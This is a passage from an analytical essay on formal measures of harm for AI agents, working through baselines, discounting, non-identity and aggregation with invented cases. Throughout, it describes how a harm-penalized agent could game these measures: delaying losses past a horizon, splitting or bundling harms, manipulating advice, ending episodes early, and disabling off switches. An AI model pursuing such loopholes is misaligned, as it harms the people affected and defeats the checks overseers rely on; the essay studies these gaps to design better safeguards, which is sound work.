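If the baseline were inaction from the current step, the fee would count as a harm of 20, since without it she would have gone on paying 90. A designer might therefore add the two scores. The car would then score 1 if it braked and 2 if it hit the pedestrian, which would give it a reason to brake. But it would also score 1 every time it accelerated towards a crossing and stopped safely, and a heavy enough penalty would keep it parked. Lindner and colleagues make a related complaint about simulations in which the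 agent does nothing after its next action, because an agent that jumps can't then plan its landing. They would rather simulate the policy the agent actually follows, but an agent penalised for harm could exploit that too, as the one that forfeited its customer's credit did.

Inaction from the start also becomes a less useful baseline the longer an agent runs. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting at all or is too small to restrain it. Definition 3 has the same weakness. Suppose that after a year a person has an even chance of faring well (utility 1) or badly (utility 0) whatever the agent does, but that her outcome if the agent acts is independent of her outcome if it doesn't. There is a one-in-four chance that she would have fared well without the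 action and fares badly with it, so the expected harm is 0.25, although the action doesn't change her expected utility.

Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of particular counterfactuals. That would reduce the harm of 0.25 to zero, but it would also erase the difference between treatment 1 and treatment 2, which have the same survival rate. A designer could instead restart the comparison every month or so, but each restart would make the agent's past actions part of the new baseline.

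Off switches are another weak point. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility penalties against a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. Agents disabled an off switch when the penalties counted only losses, but not when they counted gains as well. An agent that escapes shutdown gains options, which is why Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains. A harm measure lacks this protection, because disabling the switch harms nobody until the agent does something that people would have wanted to stop.

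### Choosing a policy to trust

Inaction is a poor baseline for an agent that has to act continuously. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee on the passenger doesn't count as a side effect. They suggested following the road as the baseline instead, but added that such policies are hard to define without referring to the task.

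Researchers disagree about what the default policy is for. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues treat it as a description of what happens by default, without assuming that this is safe, and use it to set aside outcomes that the agent didn't cause. Lindner and colleagues want a policy that avoids harm, perhaps one designed by experts, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always possible. The second view seems better for a harm measure, because an agent that has taken over driving a car shouldn't get credit for every outcome better than a crash.

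One candidate baseline is an agent that delegates every decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy that uses such an agent's expected performance as the standard. Another candidate is a comparison agreed on in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with pricing the risks of agents' actions, compares each action with doing nothing or with an equivalent that a contract identifies.

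A fixed policy, run from the start, is about as hard to manipulate as inaction from the start. Delegation is easier to manipulate, because an agent that advises the person can influence what she would have decided. If the electricity agent told her that all cheap contracts were scams, she might have chosen the 120-pound contract herself, and the measured harm would then be zero. To avoid this, we would have to compare the agent with a person it had never advised.

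A weak policy has the same loophole as a low default utility. If the agent found a contract at 85 pounds, it could add 10 pounds in fees without doing any measured harm, because the customer would have paid 95 under the charity's rule. Whether this counts as harm in the ordinary sense depends on whether the agent owed her the best price it could find.

### What she had and what she was owed

In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Adam Shimi asked whether a baseline should come with a judgement of how good it is, since some baselines describe what should happen and others describe what should not. Krakovna answered that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. A harm measure may have to rely on that input.

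In *What it means for an event to harm*, the philosopher Yan Kai Zhou (2024) offers a standard that needs less moral judgement. Under this standard, an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before. The agent's cancellation led to the electricity customer paying 120 pounds a month instead of the 100 she paid before, so the agent harmed her.

This historical baseline uses the same figure as the starting state, but the causal condition should keep the agent from interfering. If a woman gives money to her daughter, she is poorer than before, but the agent didn't cause the loss and has nothing to gain by blocking the gift. Zhou takes no position on the correct theory of causation and relies on common-sense judgements. A machine would need a formal test, such as Beckers and colleagues' definition of actual cause, which involves choosing variables.

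An agent can't change the past, but it can choose when to act. Suppose the supplier owes the customer a refund. If the agent takes the money the day after it reaches her account, she is worse off than before. If it diverts the money the day before, she is no worse off than she was, so on a plain reading of Zhou's definition there is no harm. The diner who never gets his sushi is likewise no worse off than before. Zhou argues that the definition survives objections that others have thought fatal, but a system that searches for profitable plans could still exploit the difference in how it treats those two days.

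A historical baseline can also protect an unjust arrangement. Lindner and colleagues note that side-effect penalties assume an environment that already suits human preferences. The electricity customer was already being overcharged 20 pounds a month at the start. If an agent corrects this, she gains 20 and the supplier's owners lose 20, so total utility stays the same. But the owners are worse off than before, so the correction counts as a harm of 20. With any positive $\lambda$, a harm-penalized agent would leave the overcharge in place. The two inaction baselines give the same result, because the overcharge would have continued by default.

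If the baseline is instead what each party is entitled to, taking away the 20 pounds does the owners no harm, because they had no right to it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a simple version of this standard to AI agents. It tests 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and counts any change beyond what the user authorised as collateral damage. Such damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Checking for it doesn't require predicting what would otherwise have happened, so an agent can't pass by making the alternative worse.

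But the test needs an explicit boundary for each task, and the risk was highest where the instructions were ambiguous. Authorisation also doesn't determine whether an action does harm, since the electricity customer may have authorised the agent to switch her contract at any time.

Entitlements that rest on agreements can also be changed by agreement. If the customer has a right to the cheapest available contract, the agent could send her new terms of service that replace this with a right to "a suitable contract", and she might accept them without reading them. The 120-pound contract would then give her everything she was owed. We could prevent this by giving her rights she can't sign away, but somebody would have to decide which ones before the agent started work.

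## Can harm be delayed until after it is measured?

A customer who overpays for electricity loses money every month, so a harm score can register the loss soon after the agent acts. Other losses take years to appear. Suppose a heating agent fills the walls of a woman's house with cheap insulating foam. The foam raises her welfare by 1 unit a year in years 0 to 9, but it also traps damp, and in year 15 she has to replace rotten beams, which lowers her welfare by 100 units. If the agent had left the walls alone, she would have had neither the gains nor the repair.

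With an evaluation horizon of ten years, Definition 3 of Richens and colleagues gives a benefit of 10 and no harm. If we count year 15 as well, the harm is 90. (The foam is an invented case, as are the others below that have no named source. Their scores follow from the published definitions.)

Many designers use a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a cutoff, so that a gain or loss in year $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size. The savings are then worth $(1-\gamma^{10})/(1-\gamma)$ and the repair costs $100\gamma^{15}$:

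| Yearly discount factor | Savings | Repair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.46 | 3.52 | Benefit of 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 6.51 | 20.59 | Harm of 14.08 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 10 | 100 | Harm of 90 |

The foam counts as a net benefit when the discount factor is below about 0.816. At higher factors, an agent can get the same result by delaying the loss. The beams would have to last until year 26 at a factor of 0.9, and until year 234 at 0.99. A long enough delay makes the foam a net benefit at any factor below 1.

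In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the probability that the task continues for another step. On that reading, 0.9 would be right if there were a one-in-ten chance each year that nothing afterwards mattered to anyone. A chance that the woman sells her house would not justify the discount, because the repair would still cost somebody 100.

A discount factor close to 1 can still give very little weight to distant harm. Turner and colleagues used a factor of 0.996 per step when they trained agents to avoid side effects. If a step were a day, a loss of 100 in fifteen years would count as about 0.00000003.

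### Moving the loss, the measurement or the ending

The simplest way to exploit a horizon is to push the loss past it, even if the delay makes the loss bigger. Suppose an agent earns a commission on foam and can choose between two kinds. Plain foam saves the homeowner 1 unit a year for eight years and costs her 60 in year 8, a net loss of 52. Coated foam, the kind described above, has a net loss of 90. With a ten-year horizon, plain foam scores a harm of 52 and coated foam scores none. A harm-penalized agent therefore picks coated foam, and raising $\lambda$ strengthens that preference.

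An agent can also time a temporary gain to coincide with the measurement. Suppose a financial agent's designer compares each customer's bank balance on 31 December with what it would otherwise have been. On 30 December the agent lends a customer 500 pounds, and on 2 January it takes back 650. She is 500 pounds better off on 31 December but 150 pounds worse off from 2 January on. Averaging her balance over the following year would reveal the loan's harm, but the same check would miss the harm from the foam, which looks beneficial on every date before year 15.

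A third method is to leave the timing of the harm unchanged and end the episode before it happens. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of the task, and nothing that happens after it affects the agent's score. Turner and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that died on purpose before reaching a level where points were harder to score at first. Similarly, if an agent running a hospital ward had a harm score that counted deaths on the ward, it could discharge patients who were about to die.

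A designer might respond by treating the end of an episode as a loss in itself, but this can deter the agent from finishing its task. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, and the agent could then no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The penalty counted this as a total loss of ability. When the weight on the penalty was above 1, it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent never reached it.

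### Why a step-by-step comparison misses the rot

Richens and colleagues suggest a way to train an agent that makes a series of decisions. At each step, the agent receives the person's reward $R$ minus $\lambda$ times the harm of that step:

$$h(a,s,s')=\sum_{s^*}P(S'_{\bar a}=s^*\mid a,s,s')\,\max\{0,\;R(\bar a,s,s^*)-R(a,s,s')\}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the state that followed from action $a$, and $s^*$ ranges over the states that could have followed from the default action $\bar a$. The formula compares the reward on one step with the reward the default action would have given on the same step from the same state.

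It never registers any harm from the foam. In year 0 the homeowner gets 1 instead of 0. From year 1 the agent does nothing, which is the default. In year 15 the beams give way whatever the agent does that year, so the outcome under the default is just as bad.

The repair reduces the total reward, but $\lambda$ never multiplies that loss. Richens and colleagues expect an agent trained this way to require at least $1+\lambda$ units of benefit for each unit of harm. At a discount factor of 0.8, the foam provides 4.46/3.52 = 1.27 units of gain for each unit of loss, so $\lambda=1$, which requires 2 units, should rule it out. But the agent installs the foam at any $\lambda$, because the total reward is positive and the measured harm is zero. If the designer replaced the person's reward with the agent's profit and counted her welfare only in the harm term, the repair would have no effect on the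 agent.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same gap. Its method subtracts a penalty for the chance that an action's immediate outcome is worse than a reference action's would have been. On a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients followed for 60 months, one setting of the penalty cut the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081, while the average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.11. But the harm rate only counts harm that appears within a month. If a drug combination controlled the virus at first but led to drug resistance later, the later damage would lower the patient's total outcome without adding to the harm rate for the month in which she took the drugs.

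### Simulating what happens next

Krakovna and colleagues described the problem in 2018 using a vase on a conveyor belt. If the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, so no harm shows up in a comparison with inaction. By the time the vase falls off and breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase.

Their remedy is to simulate two futures, which they call inaction rollouts. One starts from the state after the agent's action and the other from the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. In both simulations the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt. Similarly, only one simulation of the house would include the rotten beams.

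Turner and colleagues show how much the penalty can depend on what an action is compared with. In one example, an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Comparing "disable now" with "do nothing now" gives a penalty of just 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing "disable now" with being switched off gives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. In their experiments, the version of their agent that learned without simulating the future failed the off-switch test for this reason.

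The result also depends on how the simulations are compared. Turner and colleagues' planning agents compared the two futures at the ninth time step. If a step were a year, the foam would still look harmless. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up all later steps with discounting, so there is no fixed date after which harm goes uncounted. But they add up each future before comparing the two, which lets early gains cancel a later loss. If we did the same with the homeowner's welfare, using a discount factor of 0.8, the foam would again count as a benefit.

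We could compare the futures year by year and count only the losses. The foam's harm would then be 3.52 with a discount factor of 0.8, and 100 without discounting. But a vaccination would also count as harmful because it makes the patient's arm sore, however serious the illness it prevents.

The remedy also needs a good predictive model. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of their gridworlds to predict the results of inaction. Their rollout method also assumed that nothing happened at random, so they couldn't use it in the off-switch world. For the house, the model would need to include the foam's tendency to trap damp and the speed at which damp rots beams. If it left out damp, both simulated houses would stay sound and the agent could sell the foam without a penalty. A long search for the most profitable product would tend to find products with defects that the model misses.

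### When the horizon is very long

Prediction errors accumulate if a designer extends the simulations for centuries to capture delayed harm. If the chance of a model error is one in 1,000 at each daily step, the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees safety with a probability of only 2.6% over ten years.

Even with a perfect model, Definition 3 counts chance differences between two futures as harm, as in the chaotic environment described earlier, and this false harm grows with the horizon. Suppose each of a person's days is good (1) or bad (0) with equal probability, and a trivial action redraws them all at random. The expected harm to her total is about 2.8 over 100 days and about 28 over 10,000 days, or 27 years. If the action was also certain to lower her total by 1, the 10,000-day figure would rise by only about 0.5. An agent that estimated the scores with and without this loss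 from independent simulations would need tens of thousands of runs of each to tell them apart.

Over a longer period, the comparison can fail because the same people don't exist in both outcomes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would not have been you. Any policy that changes whom people meet, or when they have children, therefore changes who is born. These changes spread, and after a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy.

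### Parfit's non-identity problem

Parfit imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy and buries nuclear waste where it will be safe for several centuries. The policy raises living standards for the next hundred years. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about 40. Their lives are still worth living, and none of them would have been born if the community had chosen a safe policy. The risky policy therefore didn't make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual comparative account it didn't harm them.

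Definition 3 needs a number for $U_{\text{default}}$, but under the safe policy these people have no lives to assign a utility to. Suppose a full life is worth 1, a life that ends at 40 is worth 0.5, and there are 1,000 victims. We could do any of the following:

- **Count never existing as 0.** The policy did the victims no harm, and it benefited each of them by 0.5. The disaster scores as a benefit of 500.
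- **Leave out anyone who would not have existed under the default.** The victims contribute nothing to the score.
- **Also count the people who never came to exist.** If 1,000 other people would have had full lives under the safe policy, the risky policy did them a harm of 1,000. But any act that changed who was born would also do enormous harm, even if everyone lived equally well. A new bus timetable might qualify.

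An agent can exploit this gap without waiting three centuries. Suppose an agent at a fertility clinic saves money by skipping a test for a serious inherited illness, so it implants different embryos than it would have after testing. Some of the children are ill, but they would not have been born if the agent had run the test. As long as their lives are worth living, the agent is scored as having done them no harm.

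The answer changes if we hold some facts fixed. In a model of one radiation victim with separate variables for the policy, her existence and the leak, Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us keep her existence fixed while changing the policy to the safe one. The leak then does not happen and she has a full life, so the original policy was an actual cause of her early death. That policy harmed her if the default utility is that of a full life. It did not strictly harm her if never existing has a utility of 0, because with nothing held fixed, she would not have existed under the safe policy. Richens and colleagues' path-specific measure gives a harm of 0.5 if we leave out the policy's effect on who exists.

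This closes the gap for an agent forbidden to cause any harm, but not for one forbidden only to cause strict harm. It also has the awkward consequence that if a modeller separated a child's existence from her inherited illness in the same way, her parents would have harmed her by conceiving her, however good her life was.

Parfit thought that an act could be wrong without being worse for anybody. He proposed that if two outcomes would have the same number of people, the one in which people are worse off is worse, whoever they are. An AI system could apply this principle by comparing average welfare, but it could then no longer distinguish between treatments 1 and 2. The principle also applies only when the number of people is the same, so it would not cover a harmful policy that changed the population by even one person.

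Another reply is to define harm without the comparison. Elizabeth Harman argues that causing someone pain, disease or early death harms them even if they would not otherwise have existed. Like the causal account, this requires a list of bad states, which seems easy to write for the radiation victims. But an agent could leave future people much poorer than they might have been without this counting as harm, as long as it kept them out of every listed state.

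Caspar Hare, in *Voices from Another World* (2007), suggests that we can care about people under a description. On this view, the policy made things worse for "the people living near the waste site", even though different people would have lived there under the safe policy. This is easy to put into a formula, because a model can track the welfare of whoever occupies a place or role, but it is also easy to exploit. An agent responsible for the welfare of "the tenant of flat 12" could improve its score by evicting a poor tenant and letting the flat to a rich one. A designer could prevent the eviction by tracking existing people as individuals and future people by description, but the agent could still influence who moved in later.

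David Boonin accepts the conclusion of Parfit's puzzle, arguing in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014) that choices like the risky policy are not wrong. Someone who agrees with him has no need to revise a definition of harm that leaves such choices out, but most philosophers who write about the problem find his conclusion very hard to accept.

### Checking what is left at the cutoff

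Since long predictions are unreliable, we could stop at a fixed date and check what condition the agent has left things in. One version rewards the agent for still being able to return to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues object that this ignores the size of an irreversible change. An agent that breaks an egg to make an omelette can no longer return to the starting state, so it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire.

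Their 2020 paper proposes a reward for future tasks instead. When the agent finishes its task, it is scored as if it were given another one, chosen at random, in the world as it has left it. Each possible task is to reach a particular state. If the agent could get there in $n$ steps, and a default policy would have left it $n'$ steps away, it earns the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$ (in a world without randomness). It therefore gains nothing by creating new options, but it loses reward by destroying old ones, for example by breaking a vase that a later task might require it to fill with flowers.

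This gives some protection against late losses without predicting exactly when they will occur, but an agent could exploit it in several ways. The reward is calculated as if the agent will do whatever the new task requires. Loosening a tenant's valve therefore reduces the reward very little, because the agent could tighten it again in a step or two, even if it never does. The foam could also avoid a large penalty this way. If somebody could still remove it in year 10, before the beams rotted, a sound house in year 15 would remain reachable, even if the homeowner had no idea that her walls were damp.

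Krakovna and colleagues pointed out another weakness in 2018. Their related measure, relative reachability, counts the time needed to reach a state but not the cost. If removing the foam took one day and cost 90, the option would count as almost fully intact. A financial agent could likewise tie a customer into a ruinous contract with little penalty, as long as she could leave at any time by paying an enormous fee.

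The future-task reward also weights every state equally, so losing the option of living in a sound house might count no more than losing the option of painting the shed green. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights for relative reachability from human feedback. This would help here too, but people would have to know which options matter before they lost them.

Measuring only how much control somebody has is worse. One such measure, called empowerment, is high when an agent's actions can reliably bring about many different future states. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment could stay the same if an agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase. An agent could therefore offset the loss of a valuable option by adding a worthless one.

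*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but replaces the fixed penalty weight with one calibrated as the system runs, and offers formal guarantees on the rate of violations. This should help when violations are discovered quickly. But if the calibration depends on somebody noticing them, a loss that takes fifteen years to appear can't affect the weight in the meantime, and the agent could keep filling walls with foam until the first beams gave way.

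## Can harm be split into pieces too small to count?

An agent that can't delay a loss may still be able to divide it. Suppose an agent that manages bank accounts could take 50 pounds from a customer at once, or 1 pound a day for 50 days. Under Definition 3 of Richens and colleagues, the slower theft is no better for the agent, as long as we add up the harms. Each day's theft leaves her 1 pound worse off than if the agent had stopped the day before, and 50 harms of 1 make 50. Taking 1 pound from each of 50 customers also scores 50. (The cases without a named source in this section are again invented, and their scores follow from the published definitions.)

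We can show that this holds for any plan. Let $U_k$ be a person's utility if the agent takes the first $k$ of its $n$ steps and then returns to its default. The harm of step $k$ is $\max\{0,\,U_{k-1}-U_k\}$, and

$$\max\{0,\;U_0-U_n\}\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max\{0,\;U_{k-1}-U_k\}$$

The left side is the harm of the whole plan, and the right side can't be smaller. The inequality holds for every possible state of the hidden facts, so it also holds for expected harm. Splitting a plan therefore can't lower its measured harm, but it can raise it, because a gain at one step doesn't cancel a loss at another.

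An agent gains from splitting harm only when the rule departs from this sum. The rule might ignore small pieces, stop counting earlier harms each time the baseline moves, or count a piece only if the final outcome depended on it.

### Small losses and small risks

Nearly everything an agent does inconveniences somebody slightly, so a designer may want to ignore trivial harms. Suppose a payment agent counts only losses of at least 1 dollar. It can then take 50 cents from each of a million people and collect 500,000 dollars with a measured harm of zero. Raising $\lambda$ makes no difference. If the threshold applies to each transaction, the agent can repeat this the next day.

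A default utility is also a threshold, but it applies to how well off the person ends up. Suppose a customer has 10 dollars, the default is 9, and the agent takes 50 cents three times. The first two thefts don't count as harm, but the third does because it leaves her with 8.50. The agent is therefore penalized eventually if it keeps taking small amounts from one person, but not if it takes a dollar from each of a million people like her.

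*parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) summarises an argument by Parfit against ignoring small losses. The argument targets the claim that we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. Suppose we make this choice a million times within the same group of a million people, giving the year to a different person each time. Everyone gains one year but forgoes 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, so choices that each looked reasonable together leave everyone worse off.

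Limits on the risk of each action have the same weakness. The verifier that Bengio and colleagues describe checks each proposed action against an acceptable level of risk. If the limit is 0.1% and the agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry an independent 0.1% risk of a serious loss, the chance of at least one loss is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. An agent barred from taking a single 5% risk could instead take 50 risks of 0.1%, with a 4.9% chance of at least one loss. Keeping the chance of any loss over 1,000 actions below 0.1% would require a limit of about one in a million per action.

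This problem comes from checking only whether each action on its own is below the limit. A penalty on expected harm avoids it, because 1,000 risks of 0.1% add up to one expected loss.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Splitting can also work when the baseline moves. Sawant and Stensrud show how with a hypothetical choice between no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics for patients with latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from worst to best and use each outcome's position as its utility:

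| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
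| **Expected utility** | | **3.5** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

We could learn the shares in each column from trials, but not how the same patient would fare under two treatments, so we can only find a range for the number who would gain or lose from a switch.

If we switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, the half who recover are all better off. The other half develop a resistant infection and are better off only if they would otherwise have died, which is true of at most a sixth of all patients. So between one half and two thirds of patients benefit.

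If we then switch to weak antibiotics, the half of patients who would have had the worse kind of resistance are all better off. Some of the others may now recover without side effects, but again they make up no more than a sixth of all patients. So between one half and two thirds of patients benefit from this switch too.

But if we compare weak antibiotics with no treatment, the result reverses. Five-sixths of patients have a resistant infection. Without treatment, at most a sixth of all patients would have died instead, and the rest of those with a resistant infection would have had latent tuberculosis, which is better. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients are therefore worse off than with no treatment.

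Sawant and Stensrud don't discuss an agent that exploits this, but their figures show how one could. Suppose a hospital lets an agent change the standard treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose compared with the current one. The agent earns a commission on weak antibiotics. It can't switch to them directly, because most patients would lose, but it can make strong antibiotics the standard first and then switch from those to the weak ones.

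The agent could also go back to no treatment, since most patients would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics, and then start again. If it earned a fee for every switch, it could cycle through the three options forever, and every switch would pass the test.

Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to using a measure that records whether patients are worse off but not by how much. Average utilities, which they prefer, can't produce a cycle. They acknowledge that they built the example carefully to show the effect, adapting it from known paradoxes about probability and dice. The tie at 3.5 depends on their choice of utilities. When they instead make any cure much better than any form of the disease, strong antibiotics score 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2.

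Their result is less damaging to Definition 3, which does measure the size of each loss. With the table's figures, the first switch has an expected harm between 2/3 and 1 and no gain in expected utility, so a harm-penalized agent with any positive $\lambda$ would refuse it.

More generally, suppose the agent accepts a switch only if the gain in expected utility is at least $\lambda$ times the expected harm. If it accepts a series of switches, the total gain is at least $\lambda$ times the sum of their harms. By the inequality above, this sum is at least the harm of switching directly from the first option to the last. The agent would therefore also accept the direct switch, so it gains nothing by going in stages.

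This protection depends on weighing harm against benefit at every switch. Suppose the hospital instead forbids any change that would leave more than half of patients worse off than the current treatment would. This rule allows both switches, even though it forbids switching directly to weak antibiotics. Weighting harm more heavily can help. Sawant and Stensrud calculate that both switches fail their test if each patient harmed counts more than twice as much as each patient helped.

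### The Harmless Torturers

In the tuberculosis example, each switch makes a large difference to somebody. Parfit also considered cases in which no single contribution seems to make any difference. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) retells the best known of these cases. A thousand Harmless Torturers each press a button that gives an imperceptible electric shock to each of the same thousand people. The shocks last eight hours and together cause agony. Parfit compared these torturers with a thousand others who each give all thousand shocks to a single victim, and thought that both groups act equally wrongly.

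Suppose we measure each victim's pain by dividing the number of shocks by 100 and rounding to the nearest whole number. Both 1,000 shocks and 999 shocks give a reading of 10. If any one torturer had not pressed his button, every reading would still have been 10. Under the but-for test, therefore, nobody caused the pain, and under Definition 3 each torturer's harm is zero.

The definition of actual cause does little better. Under it, Batman's heart attack was a cause because we could hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him. Here no torturer's shock stopped another's from working, so holding facts fixed doesn't help. We have to take away 51 shocks before the reading falls to 9, so any 51 presses together are an actual cause of a reading of 10 rather than 9. But all thousand presses together are not a cause, because 51 are enough and condition AC3 excludes the surplus. By this definition,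 many groups of torturers did harm, but no individual did, and neither did all of them together.

The case is much easier if one agent presses all the buttons. Its whole plan raises each victim's reading from 0 to 10. We also get 10 if we score the presses in order and add up the scores, because the 50th press raises the reading from 0 to 1, the 150th raises it to 2, and so on up to the 950th. The other 990 presses score zero. But if we score each press on the assumption that the agent would have made all the others anyway, every press scores zero.

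Parfit thought that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. On that view, we should measure utility on a finer scale. If each shock lowers a victim's utility by 0.001, a Harmless Torturer does a total harm of 1, the same as someone who gives one victim all thousand shocks. Parfit also suggested that people who reject imperceptible harms could judge what the torturers do together.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that Parfit's arguments for imperceptible harms assume that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pain. If it isn't, each shock might leave the victim no worse off than the one before, even though the last leaves them in agony. But a designer who uses a utility function can't take this view. If a thousand shocks together lower the utility, at least one of them must lower it, and if none does, agony has a utility no lower than comfort.

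McMahan uses another case to argue against simply adding up small pains. Each of a thousand Inflictors gives a slight shock to a different thousand people, so a million people each feel one barely perceptible pain. He assumes that the Harmless Torturers' shocks are barely perceptible too, so both groups inflict the same number of small pains. But he thinks the Harmless Torturers act far more wrongly because each of them adds to somebody's agony.

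If each shock counts as 0.001 of harm, a member of either group scores 1. But we can reproduce McMahan's judgement with a utility function in which pain gets worse faster as shocks accumulate. If $n$ shocks do a victim $(n/1000)^2$ of harm, the last of 1,000 shocks adds about 0.002, while a single shock on its own adds 0.000001. A Harmless Torturer then scores about 2 and an Inflictor 0.001. If a designer gave every small loss the same value, the agent could impose all of them on one person without raising its harm score.

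McMahan thinks it makes no difference whether the rest of the pain comes from other torturers or from nature, such as hundreds of insect bites. If pain is measured on a coarse scale, an agent could therefore hide small harms by picking people who are already suffering. For example, a hospital's agent that measured pain to the nearest whole number could cut a patient's pain relief slightly and still record the same figure.

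### Hiding a loss behind a benefit

An agent can also do the reverse and combine a harmful action with a helpful one. Under Definition 3, a gain in one possible outcome can't cancel a loss in another, but gains and losses within the same outcome do cancel, because a single utility covers everything that happens to the person in that outcome.

Suppose a shopping app's agent finds a billing error, and correcting it would raise a customer's utility from 10 to 13. The agent also wants to sell her address to advertisers, which would lower her utility by 3 and earn the agent 2. If the agent maximises its profit minus $\lambda h$, where $h$ is the measured harm and $\lambda=1$, only selling the address scores 2 − 3 = −1. But if one software update does both, the customer's utility stays at 10, the measured harm is zero, and the update scores 2.

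The two parts don't have to come from the same agent. When Eve repaid the $K$ dollars that Alice had stolen from Bob, the theft became harmless by Definition 3, because without it Eve would have given Bob nothing. The path-specific measure detects the harm by holding Eve's gift fixed. If we likewise hold the billing correction fixed and remove only the sale of the address, the harm is 3.

We can't separate every loss from every gain, though, or the vaccination that leaves a sore arm would again count as harmful. We should instead ask whether the agent could have provided the benefit without the loss. The sore arm is unavoidable, but the agent could have corrected the bill without revealing the address.

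An agent could get around this question by making the two changes inseparable. It might write the update so that the billing system works only for customers whose addresses it shares. In the finished app, a customer could then have both changes or neither. To detect the harm, the modeller would have to include the version of the app that the agent chose not to write, in which the billing system works without address sharing.

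### Adding up harm in "Quantifying Harm"

Beckers and colleagues originally gave only a yes-or-no definition of harm. In *Quantifying Harm* they measure its size, then combine harms over different possible circumstances and different people. If an action caused outcome $o$ rather than $o'$, the harm relative to $o'$ is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\}$$

where $d$ is the default utility. We use whichever alternative gives the largest figure. In the two-treatment example they take the default to be a cure. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0.16, the same as when we compared it with treatment 2 alone, and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2, because it kills everyone who dies after taking it.

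The default caps how much harm the formula assigns to bundled actions. Bob ends up with 1 dollar and could have had $1+K$, so with a default of $d$, Alice's harm is $\min(d,\,1+K)-1$. If she stole 5 dollars and the default is 4, the harm is only 3.

Beckers and colleagues start by adding up the harm to each person. Splitting a harm into small pieces doesn't reduce this total. Taking 50 cents from each of a million people counts as 500,000 dollars of harm, provided that each person's default is the balance she had before. They also don't let benefits to some people cancel harms to others. In their example, a hospital could save five patients by kidnapping a healthy passer-by named Billy and taking his organs. If the default is everyone's current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody, so a hospital that minimises harm leaves him alone. A harm-penalized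 agent that adds up everyone's utility would gain five lives and lose one, so it would take the organs at any $\lambda$ below 4.

They add a penalty $\alpha$ to the sum if the average harm to some group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than $\beta$. Someone has to list the protected groups in advance. Suppose an agent harms 1,000 people by 1 unit each in a population of 100,000, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If all the victims belong to one minority of 5,000, the group's average is 0.2 against 0.01 overall, and the agent incurs the penalty. If the agent divides the victims equally between two minorities of that size, each group's average is 0.1, only 0.09 above the overall average, and there is no penalty. The penalty is a fixed amount, so once an agent has incurred it, only the ordinary sum discourages further harm to the group.

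Their treatment of probability is easier to exploit. Beckers and colleagues replace the probability of each context, meaning each full setting of the unobserved factors, with a weight $w$:

$$\text{weighted harm}=\sum_{\text{contexts}} w(\text{probability})\times\text{harm}$$

Beckers and colleagues introduce the weights to account for how people react to small risks. In their example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance if it drives 20% slower. Most people still prefer the faster car. They match this preference by giving a probability of one in 2 million a weight of zero.

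The extra risk on a single trip then gets a weight of zero. Over 10 million trips we should expect five extra deaths, but if we calculate the harm trip by trip, the total is still zero. Across the whole fleet, at least one extra death is almost certain, so if we applied the weights once to the fleet, the weight could hardly be zero.

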